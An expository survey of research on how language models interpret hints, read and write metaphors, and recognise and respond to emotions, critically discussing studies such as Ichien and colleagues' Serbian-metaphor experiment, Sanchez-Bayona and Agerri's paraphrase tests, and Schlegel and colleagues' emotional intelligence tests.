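Understanding a hint also involves responding to it properly. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied three kinds of indirect message that people send to chatbots: requests for information, requests for guidance and expressions of feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is phrased as a statement but is usually a request for help. Larger models' interpretations of such messages were closer to people's. People also rated the models' replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt drew attention to the implied meaning. The extra instructions may have improved the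 replies in other ways, but this result fits with the kettle experiment, in which models also failed to use information they had.

### Should a machine take a hint as people do?

Newer models still differ from people when the question has no single right answer. Wu and colleagues ran 50 models on experiments about language, moral judgement, cause and effect, and other everyday reasoning. On the experiments presented as text, the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.59 for the best model. Between two halves of the human group it was 0.93, after a correction for their smaller size. Larger models came closer to people, but models released between April 2024 and April 2026 improved considerably more slowly on these experiments than on tests of science, mathematics and coding. These scores combine many kinds of judgement, so they don't show whether newer models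 still misread remarks like Bob's.

It isn't obvious that a machine should answer as people do. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that theories in Grice's tradition depend on assumptions about human speakers and don't suit systems that work by prediction. He prefers probabilistic theories, particularly the rational speech act framework, because they focus on optimising communication rather than on truth. He also thinks researchers who treat machines as substitutes for people pay too little attention to how human users behave.

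His objection is weak when the speaker is a person. Nate's wife wants the garbage taken out no matter who is listening. If a household robot replied that it was staying in, it would have misunderstood her, however its mind worked. Grice may be wrong about how machines reach an interpretation, but people are still the right authority on what people mean.

Gvoždiak has a better case against tests that reward a machine simply for resembling people. In the party game, Qiu and colleagues found that the models' guesses varied less than people's. But the human guesses for each clue came from 40 different people, who may have disagreed about how cold early winter is, while each model's guesses came from one system. If one of those people had always given the same answer, we wouldn't say she had misunderstood the clue.

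The probabilistic theory he prefers has a mixed record. In the price experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the beliefs of each of three models to predict its interpretations, and the predictions' correlation with those interpretations was at most 0.64. The same calculations fit people much better, with a correlation above 0.9 with their answers. In the party game, applying the theory improved the models' clues but hardly improved their guesses. The theory may be more useful for getting better answers from a model than for explaining how the model normally reaches them.

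Human-centred theories remain useful when the machine is the speaker, because the hearer is still a person. If a chatbot tells a patient that some of her test results are normal, she will probably conclude that the others are not, and may worry about them, whether or not the chatbot intended anything by "some".

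## Can language models interpret metaphors they have not met?

Metaphors seldom have a single right interpretation. "A cemetery is a sad theatre", a line from a Serbian poem, may make one reader think of the mourners as an audience and another think of grief as a performance. Anyone testing whether a model can interpret such a line first has to decide what an interpretation is, and there are at least three influential accounts.

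### Mapping, meaning and noticing

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that a metaphor is a mapping between two areas of thought, which the words merely express. *Dissecting Incongruity* (Tong, 2026), a thesis on how language models handle metaphor and humour, gives the example "He attacked every point in her argument." English speakers commonly think of argument as war, so they already have this mapping. "Fear coiled around his heart" is harder because people don't commonly think of fear as a snake, so the reader has to build the mapping and decide which features of a snake apply to fear.

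In Grice's account, a metaphor is a kind of implicature. Someone who calls her job a jail says something plainly false, but the hearer assumes she is cooperating and looks for something true and relevant that she could have meant. An interpretation is right if it matches what she intended. The rational speech act model of "John is a shark" is a mathematical version of this idea.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "What Metaphors Mean" (1978) that metaphors have only the literal meaning of their words, with no second meaning to find. On this view, "A cemetery is a sad theatre" is false, but it makes us notice things about cemeteries, much as a photograph might. There is no fixed list of things to notice, and some may be impossible to put into a sentence. A critic who explains the line is helping other readers see what she sees in it rather than decoding a message.

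If Davidson is right, asking a model to choose the better of two paraphrases tests too little. A correct choice shows at most that the model has found one thing worth noticing in the metaphor. An examiner would also have to ask the model what else the metaphor suggests, and check whether its answers help people see more in it.

Davidson's theory suits some metaphors better than others. If a woman says that her job is a jail and a colleague replies, "No, it isn't," he is denying something other than the literal claim that she works in a jail. This is hard to explain if the literal claim is all she conveyed. His theory is more convincing for a series of experiments that Tong describes, in which people read articles that used different metaphors for crime. The metaphors affected which solutions the readers preferred, but the readers didn't realize it. They had apparently come to see crime differently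 without considering any particular claim about it.

### GPT-4 and the students

Most metaphor tests for language models have used paraphrases, because they are easy to mark. A typical item in Fig-QA, a collection published in 2022 by a team led by Emmy Liu, is "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym." The test-taker decides whether this means that the clothing smells pleasant or awful, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024) gave the 1,146 test items to OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and compared its score with those that Liu's team had reported.

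| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 94.42% |
| GPT-4 | 91.27% |
| RoBERTa, after training on 8,016 similar items | 90.32% |
| GPT-3 (2020), largest version | 68.41% |
| RoBERTa (2019), without that training | 66.18% |

GPT-4 came even closer to people than the table shows. On 3.35 per cent of the items, its reply was that neither paraphrase was right, and Ichien and colleagues counted these replies as errors. When it chose a paraphrase, it was right about 94.4 per cent of the time, the same as people. Some of the 23-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3 may come from the method. Liu's team checked which paraphrase GPT-3 gave a higher probability as a continuation of the metaphor, whereas Ichien and colleagues asked GPT-4 which paraphrase was better.

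Fig-QA is also rather easy. To understand that a maths test was "as straightforward as building a rocket ship", one only has to know that rocket ships are hard to build. Ichien and colleagues wanted metaphors that were both new and good, but psychologists who invent metaphors for experiments tend to produce weak ones. The team therefore used 55 metaphors that a literary expert had collected from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems for earlier research. These had been rewritten as "X is Y" and translated into English.

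Thirty-nine psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote interpretations of these metaphors. GPT-4 did the same in March 2023, with a new chat for each metaphor so that it couldn't learn from the earlier ones. The instructions used the word "expression" and never mentioned metaphor. Three other students, who didn't know that a machine was involved, then scored each interpretation from 0 to 2.

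GPT-4's average score was higher than every student's. But the students were writing for course credit, and some evidently didn't try very hard. The judges gave a zero to answers that were blank or made no comparison, and about 22 per cent of the students' scores were zeros, compared with about 2 per cent of GPT-4's. The judges also agreed with each other less about GPT-4's answers than about the students', although there were far fewer of GPT-4's answers to compare.

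It is unclear how much GPT-4's answers explain the metaphors. It interpreted "Love is radiance" as "Love is the glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives", which mostly replaces "radiance" with words for light and heat. For the metaphor of a cemetery as a sad theatre, it called the cemetery a "melancholic stage" on which people commemorate life's "final acts". "Melancholic stage" restates "sad theatre", though the answer also mentions mourners remembering the dead.

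The judges were told to give full marks for aptly applying properties of the source to the target, so GPT-4 could score well by extending the metaphor without saying literally what it meant. Davidson might have accepted this, since critics also explain metaphors by extending them. On Grice's account, however, we would want to know what the poet was claiming about love, and GPT-4's answer offers little beyond more imagery of light.

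### How would anyone know that a metaphor is new?

These results would be much less interesting if GPT-4's training data had included the metaphors along with explanations of them. OpenAI hasn't published that data, so Ichien and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in three ways.

First, they asked GPT-4 about two of their earlier publications that discussed some of the metaphors. It recognised and summarised one, but couldn't give any of the metaphors in it and invented others. Next, they listed the 65 source poems for GPT-4 in Serbian. It said it could analyse 14 of them, so they gave it those poems with the relevant lines missing. It couldn't supply the missing lines and wrote imitations instead. Finally, they searched Google for the English versions of the metaphors and found that 19 of the 55 had appeared online before 2022. "Love is radiance", for example, was in an English poem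 from 2016.

The first two checks are weak because a model may have learned from a poem it can't recite. The search was better, but it could only find exact wording. "Old age is winter", which Ichien and colleagues use to illustrate the task, could be familiar to a model that had never seen that exact wording, since English writers have compared the stages of life to the seasons for centuries.

Both GPT-4 and the students scored higher on the metaphors that had appeared online, and GPT-4's lead was about the same for both groups of metaphors. If its success depended on having read the exact phrases, we would expect a larger lead on the ones it could have read, so this counts somewhat against simple memorisation. But GPT-4 gave only one answer to each version of a metaphor, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

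Another approach is to measure how unlikely a metaphor is according to the model. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) uses surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns a word a lower probability. It is the same quantity as the penalty in pretraining. In "The arrested water shone and danced", the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave "arrested" a surprisal of 6.88, or a probability of about one in a thousand.

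Momen and colleagues compared surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is to a language model, with people's ratings of how novel metaphors were. For 15,155 metaphorical words from British texts, the correlation was at most 0.42, rising to 0.50 when the model was given the rest of the sentence first. In each of the three model families tested, larger models matched these ratings less well than smaller ones, but they generally did better on artificial sentences that used the same words in both novel and conventional metaphors.

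Word frequency may explain much of this. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, found that word rarity correlated at 0.66 with the novelty ratings, more strongly than surprisal did in any of the eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models from 2023. The smallest Pythia model's surprisal matched the ratings best very early in training, when surprisal reflected little more than how rare each word was.

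Surprisal is an unreliable test of whether a metaphor is new to a model. A stale metaphor may have high surprisal because it contains a rare word, while a fresh one such as "Her apology was a receipt" may contain only common words. Surprisal also can't show whether the model has read an explanation of the same comparison.

Momen and Zarrieß had one great advantage over Ichien and colleagues. Pythia's makers published its training text, so Momen and Zarrieß could count how often each word occurred in it. Researchers could search the same text for every passage that compares an apology to a receipt. Finding none would be much better evidence that the metaphor was new than a failed Google search. However, Pythia is a much weaker model than GPT-4, so it might fail to interpret the metaphor for reasons other than the metaphor's novelty.

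Even this search would not settle how different a metaphor must be from earlier ones to count as new. Jorge Luis Borges, whom Ichien and colleagues quote, said that poets keep comparing eyes to stars and time to a river, and that the variations can still be beautiful. A model that has read many such comparisons may understand the next one without inventing a mapping, and so may most human readers. A good test of a novel mapping would use a metaphor that makes sense but whose source and target writers have rarely brought together.

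### Reversed metaphors and unpublished poems

Ichien and colleagues also reversed the Serbian metaphors, so that "A man is a butterfly" became "A butterfly is a man." People often interpret a reversed metaphor as if it were in its original order. For example, a student who reads "A butterfly is a man" may explain that a man passes through stages of growth. This makes sense if the student assumes that the speaker meant something sensible but worded it oddly.

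The students restored the original direction of the metaphors in 50 per cent of their answers, and GPT-4 did so in 56 per cent. GPT-4 tended to do this for the same metaphors as the students, with a correlation of 0.79. It read "Radiance is love" as a statement about love, but interpreted "A sad theatre is a cemetery" as written, explaining that a theatre can become lifeless when it loses its purpose.

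Ichien and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 is sensitive to Grice's Cooperative Principle. A simpler explanation is that writers describe love in terms of other things more often than they do radiance. A model that tends to produce familiar kinds of sentences would then return to the original direction without using any information about a speaker. The students may have done this too. An experimenter could test the two explanations by giving the reversed version a context in which it makes sense, such as an entomologist saying it about a butterfly that keeps losing its keys. A hearer who was following the speaker should then stop changing the sentence back.

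Their last experiment used eight short English poems, six unpublished and two published since 2022. This better ensured that at least the wording was new to GPT-4. Koon Woon, a poet and editor, graded GPT-4's interpretations without knowing who or what had written them. He had written three of the poems himself, so he knew what those three were intended to mean. He rated seven interpretations excellent and one good.

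One poem compared a life to a stone skimming over water. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether the speaker was more like the stone or the child in the poem. It answered that the speaker begins as the child who watches and becomes the stone. The poet, one of the researchers, confirmed that he had intended this change. The exchange resembles Turing's oral examination on the sonnet, but it had only one question.

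Koon Woon found all eight interpretations correct about the themes but weak on how a reader feels the poem, like a beautiful meal "without zesty taste". He suspected that the critic was following a formula and might be an AI program. If interpreting a metaphor means finding what the poet meant, his grades show that GPT-4 did it well. If Davidson is right, Woon's complaint is more serious, because the interpretations named the themes without making an experienced reader see the poems more vividly. But this was one reader's opinion, and he had no human interpretations of the same poems to compare them with. Many human critics' essays would probably have struck him the same way.

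### Does word overlap explain the scores?

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*. They tested seven models, released between 2023 and 2025, on five collections of sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies that she remembers everything.

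In four of the collections, people or a model wrote one sentence of each pair by altering the other, sometimes by a single word. In one pair, spring comes "with all its blunder" in the first sentence and "with all its splendor" in the second. A model may answer correctly by detecting this difference, without interpreting what it would mean for spring to blunder. The fifth collection, Meta4XNLI, contains sentences that were not written to test metaphor.

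To see how much the metaphors mattered, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri used another language model, Command R+, to replace the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases. The most accurate of the seven models, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, did worse on the paraphrases. The table also shows the average edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. A smaller distance usually means the sentences share more words.

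| Collection | Correct, metaphor | Correct, paraphrase | Edit distance, metaphor | Edit distance, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri report averages of 92.11 per cent for metaphors and 85.85 per cent for paraphrases, but the first leaves out Fig-QA and the second leaves out Meta4XNLI. With all five collections included, the averages are 90.7 and 86.4 per cent, so the gap shrinks from about six points to about four.

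They conclude that word overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. Some of the figures support this. Qwen did best on the two collections with the smallest edit distances, and scores on these also fell most after the paraphrasing. But Qwen did better on Meta4XNLI than on Fig-QA or FLUTE, even though Meta4XNLI has by far the longest sentences and the largest distances. Edit distance also increases with sentence length even when the proportion of shared words stays the same, so these figures can't separate the two influences.

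The paraphrases are a bigger problem. Command R+ changed a sentence about a woman who had been Chanel's muse to say that she had worked as its model. Qwen's answer, that this did not imply she was Chanel's muse, was correct but counted as an error because the answer key came from the original sentence. Another paraphrase turned the steel trap into a "very sharp" mind with "an excellent memory". Qwen's answer that such a woman would not necessarily remember everything, no matter how insignificant, also seems reasonable, since people with excellent memories still forget things.

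Qwen judged 375 of the 4,315 pairs correctly in their original form but incorrectly after paraphrasing. We can't draw a conclusion from its lower scores until someone checks how many of those paraphrases changed the meaning. A better experiment would use literal paraphrases that people wrote and checked, and vary the shared words while keeping the meaning the same.

The results on Fig-QA also suggest that metaphor does affect how well some models perform. With the prompt that worked best overall, the four models with eight billion parameters or fewer scored 1.5 to 7.3 points higher on the literal versions than on the metaphors, while the three larger models scored lower. Perhaps the small models had trouble with the metaphors, while the large ones understood them and lost more from the faulty paraphrases.

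Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri show that high scores on collections of this kind are poor evidence that a model can interpret metaphors. Their objection applies less to the Serbian experiment, because GPT-4 had no second sentence to match and had to write its own interpretation.

Tong's thesis describes a more careful way to control for similar words. Her collection contains more than 10,000 acceptable paraphrases of metaphorical sentences, and 1,500 items with inapt paraphrases to detect models that rely on word similarity. For "He attacked every point in her argument", "criticised" would be a good substitute. "Assaulted" is closer to the ordinary meaning of "attacked" but wrong here, so a model that just picks the most similar word would choose it. Tong reports that the test was difficult for LLaMA and GPT-3.5, models from 2022 and 2023.

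### Reasons, pictures and ratings

Someone may understand what a metaphor means without seeing why the speaker used it. A politician who describes immigration as a flood may want to frighten people, while a teacher who describes electricity as flowing water wants to explain a circuit. Tong and her colleagues sorted such purposes into nine categories and asked language models to identify them. The models had difficulty with this too, even when the prompt included examples. On Grice's account, a hearer who doesn't know what the politician is trying to do has missed part of what he means.

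Tong's group also collected annotations for about 1,000 *New Yorker* cartoons with captions. To explain visual metaphors, Tong uses a picture of a business meeting in which one person is floating above the floor. The caption implies that they haven't made a decision. English speakers say that an undecided matter is "up in the air", usually without imagining anything in the air, but the drawing shows the phrase literally and so draws attention to the metaphor. Models that process both images and text struggled with the cartoons, particularly with combining the picture and the caption.

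*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) had 211 students and several models rate sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning, without scoring any answer as right or wrong. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and slang, but metaphor was not a separate category. The researchers compared the ratings directly, and also compared which sentences people and models treated as similar.

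GPT-4 was the closest to people on both measures. For the similarity patterns, its correlation with people ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, depending on the kind of sentence, while two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.95 or higher. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4's range was 0.60 to 0.85, but here Bollepally and colleagues put the human figure at 0.75 to 0.85, so the size of the remaining difference is unclear. Among three Gemma models from Google, the larger ones were not noticeably more like people.

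Half of the sentences were meant to be nonsense, and the models agreed with people less about these. One of them was "The dog adopted me today," which is literally false but which any dog owner would understand. A fresh metaphor often looks like a mistake until someone sees the point, so a researcher who sorts sentences in advance may label some of the best examples as nonsense.

### Steering a model towards metaphor

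A model's answers don't show directly whether it distinguishes metaphorical from literal language while processing a sentence. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for this distinction in the internal activity of seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. This activity consists of the numbers a network calculates for each token at each of its successive layers. They began with pairs of sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry":

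1. They ran the model on "The wit is dry" and saved its activity.
2. They ran it on "The skin is dry", but replaced the activity at one token and one layer with the saved activity.
3. They checked whether the model became more likely to label the sentence metaphorical.
4. They repeated this for every token and layer.

Replacing the activity at the word that differed had an effect, as expected, and so did replacing it at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Replacing it at the full stop after the sentence also had a strong effect. A full stop is neither literal nor metaphorical, so the model had probably collected information about the whole sentence there.

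Li and colleagues then averaged the activity for metaphorical sentences and subtracted the average for literal ones. The result is a direction in the model's activity, and adding it to push the model one way or the other is called steering. When models had mislabelled a sentence, steering them towards the right label corrected the answer in 54 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This shows that the direction influences the answer and doesn't merely accompany it. It didn't make the models better judges of metaphor, because the researchers already knew which way to push.

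Steering also changed the models' explanations. When asked to explain "icy" in a sentence about an icy pavement, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "extremely cold and slippery." After steering towards metaphor, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly." Across the seven models, steering turned literal explanations into metaphorical ones in 26 to 52 per cent of cases, and metaphorical explanations into literal ones in 3 to 28 per cent. Another language model judged the results and agreed with a human judge on 79 of 100 examples.

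A second method, which adjusts a smaller part of the activity, gave some evidence that the distinction is general. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the method on eight kinds of adjectives together, including temperature, taste and texture, worked better for each kind than training on that kind alone. The larger number of training examples could explain this, but when Li and colleagues used equal numbers with a Gemma model, training on all eight kinds was still at least as good for six of them.

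These results are evidence against Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's suggestion that the metaphors left in Command R+'s paraphrases showed an inability to tell metaphorical from literal language. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, labelled about 91 per cent of Li and colleagues' adjective sentences correctly. Command R+ may have kept the "sharp" mind for the same reason a person would, because the expression is so common that it hardly seems metaphorical.

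But a model that recognizes a metaphor must still interpret it. Dictionaries already list "unfriendly" as a meaning of "icy", and that meaning doesn't suit a pavement, so the model may have selected a familiar second meaning without comparing anything. Li and colleagues deliberately used short English sentences with simple patterns to make the activity easier to compare. They haven't shown that the same direction helps a model interpret a metaphor whose figurative meaning isn't in any dictionary.

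### Can a model write a new metaphor?

Ichien and colleagues were careful not to claim that models able to interpret new metaphors can also write them. As far as they knew, models could only vary metaphors that people had already written. Holyoak (2025), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, examined this ability using a single poem of his own. He had been watching a television adaptation of *The Leopard* in which a dying prince says he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a few golden specks of happiness.

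Holyoak's house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift the ruins of the neighbourhood for valuables. In his poem, "The Sifter", an old person goes through failing memories in the same way. He took three and a half months to write it. The day after he finished, he gave the prince's words to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, and asked for a poem of the same length. The model wrote one in less than a minute.

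GPT-5's poem mostly reuses the metaphors in the prompt: "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay." Two expert readers saw both poems without being told which was which, and both identified the machine's. One called it bland, and the other called it a closed system of platitudes. Holyoak adds that non-expert readers have been found to prefer the simplicity of AI poems.

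Holyoak and GPT-5 did not compete on equal terms. Holyoak chose a subject that moved him and revised his poem for months, while GPT-5 had one attempt and no criticism. The readers knew that one poem came from an AI. Koon Woon, one of the two experts Holyoak thanks, had already suspected AI authorship in the earlier study. Holyoak admits he is biased and says better prompts or further training could improve a model's poetry. His comparison is reasonable evidence of what GPT-5 wrote when simply asked for a poem, but not of the best it could do.

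Holyoak argues that the poem needed his experiences and his emotional reactions to them. This is plausible for the sifter, but another of his metaphors began with a rhyming dictionary. He needed a rhyme, found "flake", and worked out the line "what you seek is last year's first snowflake", a lovely image of something that can't have survived. He remarks that it never snows where he lives. Claude 3.5 Haiku works in a partly similar way, as it seems to choose its rhyme word before writing the line.

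He also compares a work of art to a footprint, which has to come from a foot. A perfect copy made with a tool is a fake, and he thinks a machine's poem is a fake too. If so, no machine-written poem could count against his view, however original its metaphors. The comparison may be a good reason to care who wrote a poem, but it doesn't show whether a model could have thought of the snowflake.

Momen and colleagues provide modest evidence about originality. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write 100 sentences with conventional metaphors and 100 with novel ones, using the same ten words. In a random pair with one sentence of each kind, the metaphorical word in the supposedly novel sentence is less predictable to GPT-2's second-largest version about 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could therefore make its metaphors less predictable when asked. The researchers didn't assume that these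 metaphors were truly novel, and an unpredictable metaphor can also be bad.

GPT-5 was much better at reading poetry than writing it. Holyoak gave it "The Sifter", which he had never put online, and found nothing to dispute in its interpretation. GPT-5 explained the change from builder to sifter and recognised that nobody could recover the snowflake. Its own dull poem is weak evidence that it can't understand a good one, since most people who can explain why Tennyson gave his eagle hands could not have written the line.

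## How well do language models read and answer people's emotions?

A model may be good at recognising a feeling but poor at responding to it, just as GPT-5 read poetry better than it wrote it. Psychologists had developed tests of emotional skill for people long before language models existed.

### Alfonso's supervisor

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores used for comparison come from earlier studies that validated the tests, mostly with students.

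| What the test-taker chooses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion a character probably feels | 60% | 78% |
| The blend of emotions a character feels | 67% | 85% |
| The most effective action for a character in trouble | 52% | 78% |
| What you would think in a stressful moment at work | 56% | 86% |
| What you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81 per cent and people 56 per cent, and every model beat the human average on every test.

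In one item from the first test, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The designers took their answers from a theory of appraisals much like Ortony, Clore and Collins's, in which people feel relief when something unpleasant ends. But plenty of people would feel joy when a bad boss leaves, and that answer gets no marks, so a high score means that the test-taker's answers agree with the theory.

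Experts chose the correct answers for the third test, while those for the fifth came from a theory of conflict management. In one item on the fifth test, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. The five possible responses represent five ways of handling conflict, including compromise and avoidance, and the designers made each approach the correct answer in four of the twenty items.

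Another peculiarity of the last two tests is that people say what they would think or do, not what would be best. Someone whose boss has just criticised her may admit that she would think he is always unfair, and lose marks for it. A model has no boss, so it can choose the most sensible option. This may be why the models led by 30 points on these two tests but only 18 on the two about identifying emotions.

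Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The complete items for the first three tests are online and may have been in the models' training data, but the models' lead was smaller on those tests than on the others.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. They had 467 people each take one of the original tests and its new version, without knowing that a machine had written any of the material. The average score was 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions, but scores rose from 69 to 93 per cent on effective actions and fell from 68 to 47 per cent on blended emotions. The low score on blended emotions could mean that people misunderstood the emotions or that ChatGPT-4's key was wrong.

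In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, Schlegel says the new tests were as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals. But in the paper, only average difficulty met the statistical standard for equivalence, though the other differences were small. Writing the tests is better evidence of knowledge than the scores alone, because it is harder to write a situation that fits one emotion and not four others than to choose from a list. But ChatGPT-4 had the original items to work from, and other raters found about one in eight of its scenarios rather similar to an original.

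### Feelings that people conceal

Alfonso's situation is simple, and he has no reason to hide what he feels. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on both open and concealed feelings, in Chinese and English. The models chose from 62 emotion words, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the experts' label. About a third of the items involved mixed emotions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

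| Model | Open, Chinese | Concealed, Chinese | Open, English | Concealed, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 | 58 | 60 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 57 | 60 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 48 | 57 | 33 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 | 38 | 48 | 23 |

All nine models did worse on concealed feelings in both languages. In one item, Mary discovers that her husband has been deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only clearing his phone's memory. "Oh, I see," she replies. "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The experts labeled her emotion as dissatisfaction or anger.

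Mary's question isn't natural English. She seems to be sarcastically asking "Shall I leave you two alone?", but the translation obscures the sarcasm. Lv and colleagues had the items translated back to check the meaning, but this doesn't ensure that the English sounds like something a wife would say. They also chose the 62 emotion words partly for their relevance to Chinese. The lower English scores are therefore weak evidence that models understand English speakers less well. The drop within Chinese is more convincing, although Lv and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, who might also struggle to pick the expected word out of 62.

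Some of the errors are debatable too. In another item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks whether the senior has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the junior's feeling "grievance", while the experts' answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction". Lv and colleagues say that the models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. These differ, but in English a person with a grievance is usually dissatisfied, so the labels overlap.

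Questions about tact have even less certain answers. In one, the best man has seen the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the day before the wedding the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything unusual. The experts' answer was that he should advise her to postpone the wedding if serious doubts remained, and suggesting that she talk to the groom counted as wrong. Sensible people in either country could disagree with that.

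Lv and colleagues then compared the models' replies to upset users. GPT-5 had come second in both languages on the questions with fixed answers, but its replies came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 was worse at recognising emotions, but its replies came second in Chinese and first in English. One user had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late with no gift, although he had reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. The reply from the Chinese model Doubao pointed out that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then listed communication strategies.

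Most of us would prefer Doubao's reply, but the rankings depend on the judge. Lv and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models being ranked, which they chose after comparing several candidates with professional counsellors. They also required a stronger preference before a long reply could win, which puts a model that often offers lists of options at a disadvantage. GPT-5 still came second in English at helping users to cope.

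### Eleven people's own labels

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) asked speakers to report their own feelings, whereas an expert can only guess what a fictional character feels. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with chatbots about subjects such as money, friends and politics. They could mark any change in their mood with one of 20 emotion words, and afterwards they said what kind of reply they had wanted at each turn. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then tried to predict these answers turn by turn from the transcripts.

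Ten of the models scored between 0.13 and 0.14 out of 1 for choosing the same emotion words as the speaker. With partial credit for near misses, the best score was 0.28. The word list probably explains some of the low scores. It comes from a standard questionnaire and has both "jittery" and "nervous" but not "sad", so a sad person had to choose another word, and the model had to guess which one.

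With partial credit, the models averaged 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one, and all eleven models showed this difference. They also scored lower when a conversation left someone in a lower mood (0.20) than in a better one (0.29). Both findings are worrying because unhappy people may most need a chatbot to notice how they feel. But only five participants had a diagnosis, so the first difference may come from how those five used the words. Lubrano and colleagues also suspect that the questionnaire suits them less well.

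The models' accuracy at judging how the chatbot had behaved fell from 87 per cent in the first third of a conversation to 83 per cent in the last, but they didn't get worse at reading emotions. Conversations with more than six turns were no harder than shorter ones. These results are little help in predicting what happens when someone confides in a chatbot every night for months.

The models also had to pick which of two replies a participant had preferred. Opus 4.7 was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Five models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it was the best of the eleven at reading emotions. People may not be much better at this task. Three human annotators scored between 50 and 72 per cent on seven of the conversations.

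### Is it only knowledge of descriptions?

A sceptic can argue that a model can do well on these tests by learning how people write about emotions. From enough text about employees who are relieved when their boss leaves, it can learn to associate the two without understanding relief. The same objection applies to an earlier result. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024) reports that ChatGPT-4 scored 97 on a test in which people write about how characters would feel, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. That test gives higher scores for specific and varied emotion words, which a language model can easily produce.

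In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel's team defines the ability they tested as understanding the causes, expressions and regulation of emotions. They don't claim that the models feel anything.

Much of human emotional skill is also knowledge of this kind. A counsellor who has never lost anyone may have read that people can feel relieved when a relative dies after a long illness, and are often ashamed of it. If she uses this to comfort a widower who thinks he is a monster for feeling relieved, most people would still say she understood him, even though she learned it from a book.

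A more serious weakness of the tests is that someone has already described the situation for the model. The item about Alfonso includes the one fact that matters and leaves out the rest of his life. The appraisal programs of the 1980s needed the same help. The models did worse with people like Mary, who doesn't say that she is angry. A counsellor faces the same difficulty, but she can ask questions. The models had to guess from the text they were given in both Lv and colleagues' recognition questions and Lubrano and colleagues' transcripts, so the scores don't measure how well they ask questions, which is one of the most useful things a good listener does.

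### The same words from a person

People who read replies to someone in distress often prefer the ones written by AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and still preferred the AI's replies when they knew who had written each one.

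*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a review that pooled 13 comparisons and also favoured AI. The paper warns that most of these comparisons used only text and that the raters were often not the patients. In one well-known comparison of answers to medical questions, the chatbot's replies were also much longer than the doctors', which may have made the doctors' replies seem cold.

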